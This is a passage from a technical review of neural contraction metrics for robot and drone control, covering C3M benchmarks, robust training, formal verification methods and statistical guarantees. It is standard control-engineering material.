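Sun and colleagues trained C3M on 130,000 samples per system and compared it with the leading methods of 2020. The sum-of-squares controller was Singh and colleagues' geodesic-based method. Predictive control, which re-plans a short stretch of the future at every step, came from a general-purpose library. The reinforcement learning baseline used the same network architecture as C3M and was trained on one million simulated steps. Each test started the machine away from its reference. The score was the area under the curve of tracking error divided by initial error, so lower is better. The table gives the 95th percentile of that score, with the computing time per control step in brackets.

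| System (state variables) | C3M | Sum of squares | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone (6) | 0.659 (0.41 ms) | 0.975 (3.4 ms) | 0.892 (1,968 ms) | 0.735 (0.41 ms) |
| Three-dimensional drone (9) | 0.772 (0.40 ms) | 1.103 (12.6 ms) | 0.977 (3,535 ms) | 1.416 (0.40 ms) |
| Drone near the ground (6) | 0.588 (0.36 ms) | not applicable | 0.713 (3,385 ms) | 0.793 (0.36 ms) |
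| Segway (4) | 0.704 (0.29 ms) | not applicable | failed | 1.408 (0.29 ms) |

The third system includes a neural network that models how air rebounds from the ground. Low-degree polynomials cannot approximate this network well, but C3M can still handle it. The Segway's matrix B lacks the block structure that the sum-of-squares method needs.

C3M had the lowest error on all four systems, but the comparison partly reflects how well each baseline was set up. Predictive control planned 50 steps ahead each time, and a shorter window would have run faster but sometimes failed to converge. Reinforcement learning had to learn how each system behaves from trials, while C3M used the system's equations and their derivatives. On five further systems, the gap between C3M and reinforcement learning depended on the system's difficulty. Reinforcement learning had slightly lower error on the four-variable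 car (0.275 against 0.290) and did nearly as well as C3M on a pendulum and a two-joint arm. On a second drone model, with ten state variables, its error was 2.081 against 1.239 for C3M.

The systems also converged faster than their certificates required. For the planar drone, the fitted error curve had a convergence rate of 1.15 per second and an overshoot of 3.95, compared with training targets of 0.5 per second and at most about 10.

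### Good tracking where the condition fails

Sun and colleagues noticed that their controllers tracked well even when the contraction condition failed at some sampled points. All the simulated trajectories converged.

A control loop may fail the contraction condition at some states and still converge. The condition tests one particular metric, and the loop may contract under another. Trajectories may also never visit the states where the condition fails, or pass through them only briefly. If the length of a displacement shrinks at rate 0.5 everywhere except in a small patch, where it grows at rate 1, it still shrinks overall as long as the system spends less than a third of its time in the patch.

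Good tracking is not evidence that the metric is valid, so an engineer cannot rely on the error bound √(b/a)·ε/λ just because every test flight converged. Where the contraction condition fails, a C3M controller is supported only by simulation, as is the reinforcement learning baseline. The metric may still have been worth training, since it guided the controller to lower errors. For further support, Sun and colleagues check the condition on a grid, which succeeded for the car, and provide a statistical guarantee that relies on test trajectories and does not use the metric.

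### Training against disturbances

C3M trains without disturbances, and the tube's radius is calculated afterwards from the overshoot factor and the contraction rate. With an overshoot factor of 10 and a rate of 0.5, the gain is 20, so a disturbance of size 1 gives a tube of radius 20, which is too wide to be useful to a planner. Sharma and colleagues therefore included the tube's size in the training objective.

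An extension of C3M starts from the robust control contraction metrics of Zhao and colleagues, whose two inequalities bound the gain α from the disturbance to chosen outputs such as position or thrust. Each training sample includes a disturbance. The loss penalises violations of both inequalities, keeps C3M's two auxiliary terms, and adds α as a term. The networks have the same form as in C3M, and training again uses 130,000 samples.

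The loss gives α the same weight as the average violations, so training can reduce the total by lowering α while letting the violations grow slightly. The final α is a bound only if the inequalities hold.

After training, Sharma and colleagues freeze both networks and minimise α again for different outputs. Choosing the motor inputs as the outputs gives a tube for the thrust, which C3M has no comparable way to provide.

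The method was tested in simulation with disturbances of up to 1, and each of 100 runs started on the reference. For the three-dimensional drone, its position error averaged over each run was 0.032, compared with 0.051 for a C3M controller and 0.16 for the convex robust controller. For the planar drone, the errors were 0.064, 0.074 and 0.10 respectively, and on the other two systems the neural controllers were nearly equal. Computing the input took about a fiftieth of the time the convex robust controller needs to find its geodesic.

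The new tubes were also much narrower than C3M's, partly because they bound only the error in position, while C3M's bound the error in all state variables at once. Position is what matters for avoiding obstacles. In a field of obstacles, a planner found a safe route for the planar drone with the new tube but not with the C3M tube.

The inequalities that the narrower tube depends on failed at some training and test samples, about as often as C3M's did. The tracking error stayed inside the tube in tests, but the tube was considerably wider than the error, so the error could have stayed inside even if the tube's guarantee were invalid. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that soft penalties make it hard to satisfy the inequalities at every state, and that training with them can be brittle. The target contraction rate matters most. If it is too high, training finds no stabilising controller, and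 if it is too low, the machine responds slowly.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Most drone models describe orientation by three angles, which become degenerate at certain orientations. *Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods* (Lo, Qian and Liu, 2026) uses a rotation matrix instead. Rotations form a Lie group, a smooth space whose elements can be combined and undone. A rotation matrix has nine entries but can change in only three independent ways, so with position and velocity the drone has fifteen coordinates but nine independent directions of motion. The paper defines the metric on those nine directions, which makes W a 9 × 9 matrix and keeps every displacement consistent with an actual rotation.

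Training used 131,072 samples and a loss close to that of Sharma and colleagues, except that it stops rewarding a smaller α below a chosen target of 0.7. Training ended at α = 1.268. In a simulated spiral flight with a disturbance of size up to 1, the output deviation, which combines position and control effort, stayed below 1.268. A controller trained without disturbances and a hand-designed geometric controller both exceeded that value. Adding an estimator that measured the wind and corrected the plan reduced the deviation further. The comparison covers only one flight with one disturbance pattern. The inequalities were not checked between samples, and the samples covered roll and pitch angles only up to 57 degrees.

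Other work applies joint training to several drones that carry a load on cables. *A Robust Neural Control Design for Multi-drone Slung Payload Manipulation* (2025) trains assuming no disturbance and uses a separate estimator to handle wind. It also passes the correction through a saturating function, which limits how much the network can change the planned input. In *Contraction-based Neural Control for Cooperative Aerial Payload Transportation with Variable-length Cables* (Lo, Qian and Liu, 2026), the drones can also change the length of the cables, for example to pass through a low gate. The equations split so that the load's motion does not depend on the cable lengths, and only the load's part needs a metric. For three drones, that part still has 24 state variables. The split assumes that the cables stay taut, and the results come from simulation.

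*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* removes one source of violations by building the Killing condition into the metric network. If B is constant, a fixed first layer passes the network only the part of the state that the inputs do not drive directly. W then cannot change along an input direction, so the condition holds exactly without a penalty. If B varies, the designer can first make the inputs part of the state, as both drone studies in the previous section did with thrust.

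### What a low training loss establishes

The network architecture guarantees that the controller outputs the reference input when the state is on the reference trajectory, and that the upper metric bound b is at most 1/w. The contraction condition and the lower metric bound a depend on training. A low training loss doesn't guarantee that they hold at every state, because the loss is an average over samples.

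The average loss does not show how the violations are distributed across states. If the left side of the contraction condition exceeds zero by at most s at every state, the guaranteed contraction rate falls from λ to λ − s/(2a). With λ = 0.5 and a = 0.1, a violation of 0.05 everywhere halves the guaranteed rate to 0.25, and a violation of 0.1 removes the guarantee. A few large violations can produce the same average loss, and then the condition may hold at no positive rate in part of the region.

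Counting violations of the contraction condition on fresh samples is more informative. If 130,000 new samples show none, then with 95 per cent confidence the condition fails on less than 0.0023 per cent of the sampled volume. But a drone that tracks well spends its time in a tiny part of that volume, where its state x is close to the reference state x\*. If x and x\* are drawn independently and uniformly from the same ranges, as in C3M's definition of the loss, the chance that all six variables of the planar drone agree to within a tenth of their range is 0.19⁶, or 0.0047 per cent. About six of the 130,000 samples fall in this region, and the condition could fail on nearly half of it without contradicting the 95 per cent bound. For nine variables the chance is one in three million, so the test would probably include no samples from the region. Sampling x close to x\* easily fixes this, but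 the engineer then has to show separately that the state stays close to x\*.

The 2021 overview states a theorem that gives the usual exponential error bound for jointly trained controllers, assuming that the learned controller stays within a fixed distance of some contracting controller throughout the region. Joint training never computes that contracting controller, so nobody can measure the distance, and a small loss does not bound it. Getting the error bound without this assumption requires proving that the contraction condition holds between the sampled states as well as at them.

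## Proving a trained metric valid over a whole region

To prove that the contraction condition also holds between the sampled states, an engineer needs a bound on how much the condition can change from one sample to the next, or across a whole box of states. A tighter bound lets the method handle more state variables.

Let g(x) be the largest eigenvalue of the left side of the contraction condition at state x, so the condition holds wherever g(x) ≤ 0.

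### Grids and Lipschitz constants

Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L and every state in the region lies within a distance τ of some grid point. If g is at most −Lτ at every grid point, it is at most zero throughout the region, because g can rise by no more than Lτ over a distance τ.

Sun and colleagues verified a C3M controller for the four-variable car this way. They proved a formula that gives a Lipschitz constant for g from the sizes and Lipschitz constants of the metric, the controller's Jacobian and the car's equations, and obtained L = 616.8. Their grid check covered positions within 5 units of the origin on each axis, every heading, speeds between 1 and 2, and tracking errors of at most 0.1 in each variable. They certified a contraction rate of 0.1, a tenth of their usual training target for this car.

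The formula in this proof needs a Lipschitz constant for dM/dt. Sun and colleagues estimated it as the steepest slope they found at 10,000 random states, but the region may contain steeper slopes. They also simplified the controller to make its slopes easier to bound.

The guarantee is also narrow. With an overshoot factor of 10, the target in C3M's training, the gain at this rate is 100. The error is then guaranteed to stay below 0.1 only if the car starts within 0.01 of its reference, and there is no guarantee under a steady disturbance larger than 0.001.

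Grids also become unaffordable as the number of state variables grows. Take a box in which each of n variables lies between −B and B, with N grid points along each axis. The centres of the grid cells are the states furthest from the grid, at a distance of B√n/(N − 1). If g is at most −s throughout the box, the check succeeds once L times this distance is no more than s. This gives the count that Preciado derives:

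N ≥ 1 + B√n·L/s.

With B = 1, L = 10 and s = 0.1, a grid over two variables needs 143 points per axis, or about 2 × 10⁴ in total. Ten variables need 318 per axis, or about 10²⁵ in total, which would take 300 million years to check at a billion evaluations per second. Reducing L to 1 would still leave about 10¹⁵ points.

### Logic solvers

A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver takes a formula made of equations and inequalities, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To verify a metric, an engineer uses the solver to search the region for a state that violates the contraction condition. If the solver proves that none exists, the metric is valid throughout the region.

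Fitzsimmons and Liu proved trained metrics valid over a whole region in *Computation and Formal Verification of Neural Network Contraction Metrics* (2024), for systems without a control input. According to Preciado, their training loss penalises the square of every positive eigenvalue of the matrix in the contraction condition at sampled states, and a solver then checks the trained metric.

Fitzsimmons and Liu use Sylvester's criterion to turn the matrix inequality into inequalities on determinants of the matrix's submatrices. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explain why this is hard to scale in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. With two state variables there are three determinants to check, and with twelve there are 4,095. A strict inequality in twelve variables needs only twelve determinants, but the largest, written out in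 full, is a sum of 479 million products, and the network appears in all of them.

The three benchmark systems that Li and colleagues took from Fitzsimmons and Liu each have two state variables. Sun and colleagues report that SMT solvers could not handle the networks in their experiments, which have 128 hidden units.

### Bounding a computation over a box

*Bound propagation* computes guaranteed limits on the output over a whole box of inputs. The simplest version passes intervals through the computation one step at a time. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes x − max(0, x), where max(0, x) is a common type of network unit. The unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between −2 and 1, but the true range is −1 to 0. The interval is too wide because the method treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated, so one can be 1 while the other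 is −1.

*Linear* bound propagation keeps the dependence on x. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) lies on or below the line 0.5x + 0.5 and on or above the line x. The difference x − max(0, x) is therefore at most x − x = 0 and at least 0.5x − 0.5, which is never below −1. Both limits are exact here. In a larger network they usually are not, but they are much tighter than interval bounds.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program α,β-CROWN uses such bounds. The program first looks for a violation by following the gradient of the condition from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds over the whole box. If these are too loose to show whether the condition holds, it cuts the box in two, usually along the variable that contributes most to the bound, and repeats the calculation on each half, a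 procedure called *branch-and-bound*. Linear bounds are tighter on small boxes, so if the condition holds with some margin, the program will eventually verify it unless it reaches the time limit first.

Branch-and-bound can verify a large box in one step where the condition holds by a wide margin and use small boxes only where it barely holds, whereas a grid has the same spacing everywhere. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time. In the worst case, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

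### A check that needs no Jacobian

Networks built from max(0, x) units have kinks, so Li and colleagues' 2025 method compares pairs of nearby states instead of using the Jacobian. For a system that moves in steps, x(k+1) = f(x(k)), it requires

(f(x + δ) − f(x))ᵀM(f(x))(f(x + δ) − f(x)) ≤ α²δᵀM(x)δ

for every state x in the region and every small δ that keeps x + δ in the region. The left side is the squared length of the gap after one step, and α is the contraction factor per step. Li and colleagues prove that the system then contracts, at a factor as close to α as one likes, provided that f is continuous and the region is open, connected and forward-invariant. The inequality compares two numbers, so α,β-CROWN can check it without determinants. The cost is that the verifier has to search over x and δ together, which doubles the number of variables.

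Both sides of the inequality are zero at δ = 0, so even slightly loose bounds cannot show whether it holds there. The same difficulty arises at the equilibrium in the Lyapunov example of the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues, which allows a tolerance of one millionth. A fixed tolerance in the contraction inequality would weaken the result, because the proof relies on arbitrarily close pairs of states.

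A Lyapunov function V defines the forward-invariant region. Within a box, the verifier proves that wherever V is below a threshold c, the next state stays in the box and V falls by at least a fixed fraction. The contraction check covers the whole box but skips pairs with a state outside the set where V < c.

Li and colleagues find the metric by *counterexample-guided training*. In each round, a gradient search looks for pairs (x, δ) that violate the inequality, and the program adds them to the training data and retrains the metric. The search takes much less computation than the verifier, which checks only the finished metric. Training begins on the set where V is below a tenth of the threshold and extends to the full set in ten stages.

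They tested four systems, each with two state variables and a time step of 0.05 seconds. The table gives the share of the forward-invariant region's area over which they verified contraction. For comparison, they also tried the constant metric M = P from a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx.

| System | Neural metric | Constant metric | Verification time, neural metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
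| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 88.6% | none | 5.8 hours |

The neural metrics covered much more, but the comparison somewhat understates what constant metrics can do, because Li and colleagues did not choose P to make the contraction region large. A search over constant metrics might have found one with a larger region.

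The pendulum is the only system in the table with a learned controller, and its check took at least seventy times as long as any other. Li and colleagues describe the result as the first certified contraction region for a nonlinear system with a neural state-feedback controller. The proof applies to the discrete-time model, which only approximates the pendulum's continuous motion.

They also advise against strong penalties on large network weights, because such penalties push b/a towards 1 and so require something close to contraction in ordinary distance. Following this advice makes a certificate easier to find but may widen its tube.

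### Training until the proof succeeds

Davydov divides the region into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to bound every entry of the left side of the contraction condition over each box. The training loss uses these bounds, so a loss of zero proves that the metric is valid over the whole region. The method needs bounds on both the networks' outputs and their Jacobians. A network's Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and the slopes of its activation functions. Davydov chose activation functions whose slope increases with the input, so the slopes at the two ends of an input interval bound all the slopes in between.

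For each box, Davydov builds one constant matrix G. Its diagonal entries are the upper limits of the corresponding intervals, and its off-diagonal entries are the largest absolute values the intervals allow. If C is the left side of the contraction condition at any state in the box, then vᵀCv ≤ |v|ᵀG|v| for every v, where |v| is v with each entry replaced by its absolute value. So if G has no positive eigenvalue, the condition holds throughout the box. The loss is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of all these matrices.

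For the pendulum from the first section, training began on a box extending 1.8 degrees and 0.05 radians per second either side of upright and at rest, divided into 256 smaller boxes. The program enlarged the region each time the loss reached zero and divided it more finely whenever training stalled. After 20,000 passes the region had reached its full size, about 160 degrees either side of upright. The controller's output layer limits the torque to four times the maximum that gravity can exert on the pendulum, so the proof accounts for this limit.

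However, the analysis sets λ = 0 for simplicity. The condition then implies only that the distance between trajectories under M never grows, and the error bound √(b/a)·ε/λ is infinite. The method works the same way for a positive λ, which is needed for a finite error bound. Slack in the finished metric would also raise the rate above zero.

The test on G also weakens as the number of state variables grows. The n × n matrix whose entries are all −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but making its off-diagonal entries positive makes its largest eigenvalue n − 2, which is 0 for two variables and 8 for ten. Changing the off-diagonal sign of a single 2 × 2 matrix never alters its eigenvalues, so this weakness could not appear in the pendulum example, which has only two state variables.

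### Scaling to a ten-variable drone

Davydov, with Akash Harapanahalli and Samuel Coogan, handled ten state variables in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. They replaced intervals with linear bounds and the test on G with an exact one, and they rearranged the contraction condition to lose less accuracy.

The rearrangement uses the form M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, where a network computes Θ. They define

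H = Θᵀ(dΘ/dt + Θ(A + λI)) + a(A + λI).

H + Hᵀ equals the left side of the contraction condition in its usual form, so the condition holds exactly when vᵀHv ≤ 0 for every v. The two forms agree at any single state but give different bounds over a box. For a system with one state variable, suppose Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, dΘ/dt between −2 and −1.5, and A between −1 and 1, with λ = 0.5 and a = 0. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1.5 for the usual form, which leaves the condition unproved, and an upper limit of 0 for H, which proves it. The usual form has a looser bound because multiplying everything out makes Θ appear more times, and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate number.

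Bounding H over a box gives an interval for each entry, and the condition must hold for every matrix within those intervals. With ten variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose an endpoint for each entry. But for a given v, the worst choice for the entry in row i and column j depends only on the sign of vᵢvⱼ, so it is enough to check one matrix for each sign pattern of v, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matrices, as Rohn proved in 1994. This test finds the exact worst case within the intervals, but with twenty variables it would need about a million matrices for each box.

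The drone model is the ten-variable one that Singh and colleagues used, with thrust as a state variable. The program started training on a region one hundredth of the intended size and enlarged it whenever the loss reached zero. The final region covers positions within 10 metres of the origin on each axis, velocities up to 5 metres per second on each axis, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, yaw up to 90 degrees, and thrust within a third of its hovering value. Covering this region took only 100 boxes because the program subdivided only roll and pitch. Training the controller and the metric, including the proof, took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

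To follow a path, the drone applies

u = π(x) − π(x\*) + u\*.

On the reference, this controller outputs exactly u\*. Its closed loop differs from the one verified in training only by the extra input u\* − π(x\*), which does not depend on x. Because the metric satisfies the Killing condition and B is constant, this extra input leaves the contraction condition unchanged. The same verified region therefore works for every feasible reference that stays far enough inside it. Each control step takes two evaluations of the network.

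### What the drone's certificate guarantees

The program required a = 1, b = 50 and λ = 0.1. The overshoot factor is therefore √50, or about 7.1, and the tube radius approaches about 71 times the size of the disturbance. The guaranteed bound on the error takes about seven seconds to halve.

The proof also requires the tube to stay inside the verified region. If the reference keeps roll and pitch at zero, as in hovering or straight flight at constant speed, and stays well away from the region's other limits, the nearest edge is the tilt limit of 22.5 degrees, or 0.393 radians. Dividing this by the overshoot factor gives 0.055, the largest initial error that the theorem covers with these bounds. This is 5.5 centimetres if the error is all in position, or 3.2 degrees if it is all in tilt. For a reference that banks at 15 degrees, the limit is 0.019.

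For a drone that starts exactly on the level reference, the guarantee holds only for disturbances up to 0.0055 metres per second squared, because 71 times that value reaches the tilt limit. Even the very weak wind in Singh and colleagues' study was 18 times this limit on disturbances.

These figures are pessimistic, since 50 is only the cap training imposed on b. They are also based on balls in ordinary distance, which are smaller than the set the theorem covers. Finding the exact set would require computing geodesics. A designer could instead train for a smaller b or a larger λ, but the loss would be harder to bring to zero.

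The proof does not show that the region is forward-invariant, and training does not limit the inputs that the controller can command. The paper leaves both to future work. In simulation, the controller flew four paths from starting states sampled across the whole region, some of them several metres from the path. Some trajectories left the verified region, then returned and converged to the path. For nearly all the sampled starts, simulation is the only evidence of convergence. The paper suggests that the closed loop may be more robust than the proof can show, because the bounds are overestimates.

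### Valid metrics that fail the check

A verifier with loose bounds can reject a valid metric. The grid check requires g ≤ −Lτ, so a grid point where g is −0.01 may fail even though the contraction condition holds there. Preciado's November 2026 study examines what happens when training continues on such rejections.

The main experiment used the two-state system from the second section on the box where |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 2, at a rate of 0.4. The metric had nine trainable parameters. After each rejection, the program added up to 60 of the worst grid points to its training data, along with randomly shifted copies, and trained for up to 500 more steps. It ran for at most 12 rounds. Preciado ran each version from 20 random starting points and rounded every bound in the unfavourable direction so that rounding errors could not produce a false proof.

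In the version with 121 grid points per axis, the training loss used a margin of 0.05, which was smaller than the margin Lτ that the verifier required. In 19 of 20 runs, the loss and its gradient became zero once the metric met the training margin, so further training changed nothing and the verifier kept rejecting the metric.

When the metric was trained for 1.3 times the margin that the verifier required at each round, all 20 runs on the same grid diverged. Increasing the slack made the metric vary more steeply, which raised the bound on L and therefore the next required margin. In the worst run, the bound on L grew by a factor of about ten million. On a grid with 2,001 points per axis, the same procedure certified 19 of 20 runs, typically after two rounds of retraining.

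Preciado also proves that a training program can keep scaling up the metric without ever reaching the required margin. The contraction condition is linear in M. If a metric has a slack of 0.05 and the verifier requires 0.1, doubling M raises the slack to 0.1 and the requirement to 0.2. Each doubling meets the previous requirement but not the new one. Dividing g by the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, removes the incentive to scale M because scaling does not change the ratio. The divergence in the experiment had a different cause, since the runs already used this ratio.

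The resolution of the check mattered, but neither safeguard helped on the finer grid. Preciado tried all four combinations of plain or divided g with a fixed or matched margin, and they certified 20, 20, 20 and 19 of 20 runs.

When a verifier rejects a metric, it therefore makes sense to refine the check before retraining. Preciado rechecked three finished metrics with a method that subdivides boxes only where necessary. It needed 47 to 121 boxes and at most 0.12 seconds per metric, whereas the grid check used 4 million points and took about three seconds.

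Adding a third state variable sharply increased the number of boxes needed. On a three-variable system, the verifier certified 11 of 20 runs, using about 10,000 boxes for each, and reached its limit of 12,000 boxes on the other nine.

Neural metrics were harder to verify than the nine-parameter ones. Preciado certified 13 of 20 runs on the original two-state system, using a network of only six hidden units and a grid of 64 million points. The median bound on L was nearly fifty times as large as for the nine-parameter metrics. Preciado also changed the training settings, so the network may not be the only reason.

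### Benchmarks that a constant metric solves

The constant metric diag(12, 1) certifies the two-state system at the same rate, so that system did not need a learned metric. The constant metric has an overshoot factor of 3.5, while the median for the certified nine-parameter metrics is 6.5. The learned metrics contract only slightly faster, which does not offset their larger overshoot, so their tubes are nearly twice as wide.

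Preciado also tested the two-machine power system from Fitzsimmons and Liu, a model of two electrical generators that have to turn in step. Its state variables are the deviation of the angle between the generators from its balanced value and the rate at which this angle changes. Preciado aimed to certify a contraction rate of 0.05 on boxes in which both variables are at most 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, using a six-unit network as the metric.

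Three training methods had the same limits on training steps and verification. The first trained on counterexamples, the second used the same loss on fixed random samples, and the third used the loss of Fitzsimmons and Liu, also on fixed samples. On the smallest box, they certified 20, 20 and 18 of 20 runs, respectively. On the two larger boxes, they certified none. Training on counterexamples therefore gave no advantage over fixed samples within these limits. With eight times as many boxes allowed for verification, two of the counterexample-trained metrics passed on the middle box, so they were valid but had failed under the original limit.

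None of the boxes is forward-invariant. Preciado used the system's energy, which never increases, to find a forward-invariant set inside each one. In the smallest box, this set extends to rates of change of about 0.15, and every trajectory that starts in the set converges to the balanced state at the certified rate.

A constant metric, the matrix with rows (1, ½) and (½, 2), also certifies the smallest box. At the edge of the middle box the slowest eigenvalue is −0.053, so a constant metric could at best barely meet the required rate of 0.05. The largest box, where all three methods failed, needs a metric that varies with the state. The force that pulls the generators back towards balance weakens beyond a deviation of 0.52 radians, and at 0.75 the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of about +0.29, so some small displacement grows there under any constant metric.

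Li and colleagues did verify a neural metric for the same power system over their whole forward-invariant region, about three times the area their constant metric covered. Their result is not directly comparable with Preciado's because they used a stepwise model and a set bounded by a Lyapunov function. That set excludes the corners of the surrounding box, where Preciado also required the condition to hold.

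## Statistical guarantees when the dynamics are learned from data

Every proof in the previous section starts from equations for the machine, which an engineer does not have when working only from recordings of a robot or a simulator that exposes no formulas. Infinitely many sets of equations fit any finite set of recordings, and some of them describe machines that do not converge. A guarantee therefore requires an extra assumption about the machine, such as a known limit on how fast its dynamics can vary, or else it holds only with some probability.

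### Learning a certificate from trajectories

Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, train certificates for a closed loop dx/dt = f(x) with unknown f. They draw n starting states independently from a fixed distribution and record the trajectory from each, measuring every state variable. Differentiating a recording gives dx/dt, which is enough to test a Lyapunov function V, because dV/dt is the gradient of V dotted with dx/dt.

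The contraction condition involves the Jacobian A of the dynamics, which a single trajectory does not reveal. A second trajectory, started a tiny displacement δ from the first, provides the missing information. The gap between them obeys dδ/dt = Aδ, so its measured rate of change gives Aδ even when A is unknown, which makes it possible to check whether δᵀMδ falls at the required rate. This is easy in a simulator, but on hardware, noise and wind could easily swamp the difference between two runs that start a millimetre apart.

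Training looks for a certificate that satisfies its inequality with a margin γ at every moment of all n recorded trajectories. The *violation probability* is the chance that a new trajectory, started at random from the same distribution as the recorded ones, breaks the inequality at any moment. For a family of certificates with k adjustable numbers, Boffi and colleagues prove that, with high confidence over the draw of the recordings, this probability is at most k/n up to constants and powers of log n. For polynomial certificates m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m lists d monomials, they sharpen the bound to about d/n. Six variables give 28 monomials up to degree two, so the bound scales with 28 even though Q has 406 free entries.

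The theorem gives the rate at which the violation probability falls, but not a usable number for a particular robot. The bound also grows as 1/γ² and contains an unspecified constant. Even if all these factors were 1, a metric network with 12 inputs, 128 hidden units and 78 outputs has 11,726 weights, so a violation probability of 1 per cent would need 1.2 million trajectories. Testing the metric once it is fixed takes far fewer. If 300 new trajectories produce no violation, the violation probability is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many weights the network has.

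In one experiment, Boffi and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot that receives a random push while standing and recovers under a hand-tuned controller. They trained a Lyapunov function on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 new ones. Over 30 trials, the median upper confidence limit on the violation probability was 1.11 per cent.

Researchers tested a contraction metric on a six-variable system that moves downhill on a nonconvex function. With 4,000 training trajectories, the limit was 5.85 per cent. That test follows only one displacement per trajectory, but the contraction condition must hold in every direction. When they checked every direction at 99 per cent of the target rate, the limit was 5.35 per cent. At the full rate the metric seldom passed, evidently because training had left it almost no slack.

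### From a violation probability to a region

A violation probability of 1 per cent is weaker than a proof over a whole region, because it does not show where the violations occur. They may be harmless, since a machine can converge where a particular certificate fails, but they may also fill a region around a second resting point from which the machine never returns. The figure also applies only to a single run. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one violation is 63 per cent. If the machine in service tends to start near the second resting point, the figure no longer applies.

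Boffi and colleagues turn the probability bound into a guarantee over a region by assuming that the unknown system is incrementally stable. Suppose the starting region is a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions and bad starts fill a fraction ε of it. A ball of radius greater than r = ε^(1/p) has more volume than all the bad starts together, so every start that is not too close to the edge has a good start within about r. Incremental stability keeps the two trajectories close for all time. Since the terms of the inequality vary smoothly, it holds along both trajectories at a slightly lower rate, except in a small ball around the target, where V is too small to absorb the difference.

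The distance r shrinks very slowly with ε in high dimensions. With ε = 1 per cent, r is 0.1 for two state variables and 0.68 for twelve. Reducing r to 0.1 with twelve variables requires ε = 10⁻¹², which no realistic number of recordings could achieve. A small r is even harder to reach for metrics, because the bad set then includes directions of displacement as well as starting states, and ε has to fall roughly as r^(2p−1).

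For metrics, the theorem also requires a stronger assumption, that the true system already contracts under some metric at the target rate. It therefore cannot prove from recordings alone that an unknown machine contracts. It shows that the learned metric is valid, at a slightly lower rate, at the states that trajectories reach before displacements have shrunk below a certain length. An engineer with independent reasons to believe that the machine contracts can use the theorem to justify an explicit metric and a tube based on it.

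### A conformal limit on the tracking error

The statistical guarantee that Sun and colleagues give for their C3M controllers relies on *conformal prediction*, a method for turning past scores into a limit on the next one. They draw n test configurations independently, each made up of a starting state, a reference starting state and a reference input signal. They run the controller on each and summarise the error curve in a score, such as the area under it. If a new configuration comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Let q be the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, when the n scores are sorted from smallest to largest. Then

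Pr(new score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

For 100 runs and α = 0.05, q is the 96th smallest score. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite limit is possible at that level.

Sun and colleagues print the bound as Pr(new score ≥ q) ≤ 1 − α, which at α = 0.05 would let 95 per cent of new runs exceed the limit. The ranking argument in their proof supports the much stronger statement above. For their planar drone, that statement means a new run scores at most 0.659 with probability at least 95 per cent. The same argument works for any controller, with or without a certificate, so it also gives the reinforcement learning baseline a limit of 0.735.

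The 95 per cent is an average over both calibration sets and configurations. With 100 calibration runs, the true share of new runs below q typically varies by about two percentage points from one calibration set to another. The guarantee could also hold if 4 per cent of starting errors always led to a crash, although it would be useless to a drone with one of those starting errors. A drone that flies near walls needs the largest error as its score, because the area under the error curve can be small even when the error is briefly large.

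### When the references change

The ranking argument fails when new runs come from a different source than the calibration runs. Sun and colleagues built their reference trajectories from randomly weighted sine waves of preset frequencies. The planar drone's starting errors were at most 0.5 in each variable, and there was no wind. A planner that steers through a warehouse produces straight lines and tight corners, so the limit q is not guaranteed to hold for its runs.

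The loss of coverage is at most the *total variation distance* between the two sources, the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. If a fifth of the planner's references are of a kind that the calibration runs never include, this distance is at least 0.2, and the guarantee drops from 95 per cent to 75 per cent or less. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), which plans with learned dynamics but without contraction, uses conformal prediction with more weight on calibration samples that resemble the planned run. The loss of coverage then depends on a weighted average of the distances, so it can be smaller, but concentrating the weight on a few samples tends to make the limit looser. Weighting also cannot help with a manoeuvre that resembles nothing in the calibration set. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic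 Systems* (2026) combines this weighting with contraction theory.

### Estimating the model's error

A planner needs a tube around untried routes, which a bound on past tracking scores does not provide. Chou and colleagues' planner derives its tube from a bound on the model's error, so the tube's validity depends on their estimate of L, the Lipschitz constant of that error.

Every slope measured between two samples is at most L, so the largest measured slope can underestimate L but never overestimate it. If a random pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a steep slope, a sample of 10,000 random pairs has a 37 per cent chance of including none. To correct the estimate using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, one records the largest slope in each of many batches, fits a distribution to these maxima and estimates its upper limit with a stated confidence. That confidence is valid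 only if the distribution fits well. If the estimate is at least L, the error bound holds at every state and for every route at once, whereas a conformal guarantee has some chance of failing on each run.

Gaussian processes are a common alternative that return an error bar with every prediction, based on an assumed *kernel*, a function that describes how similar the dynamics are at two nearby states. *Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis* (2025), which studies a two-legged walking robot, notes that the resulting error bounds can be very conservative when data are scarce and can underestimate the error when the kernel is poorly chosen.

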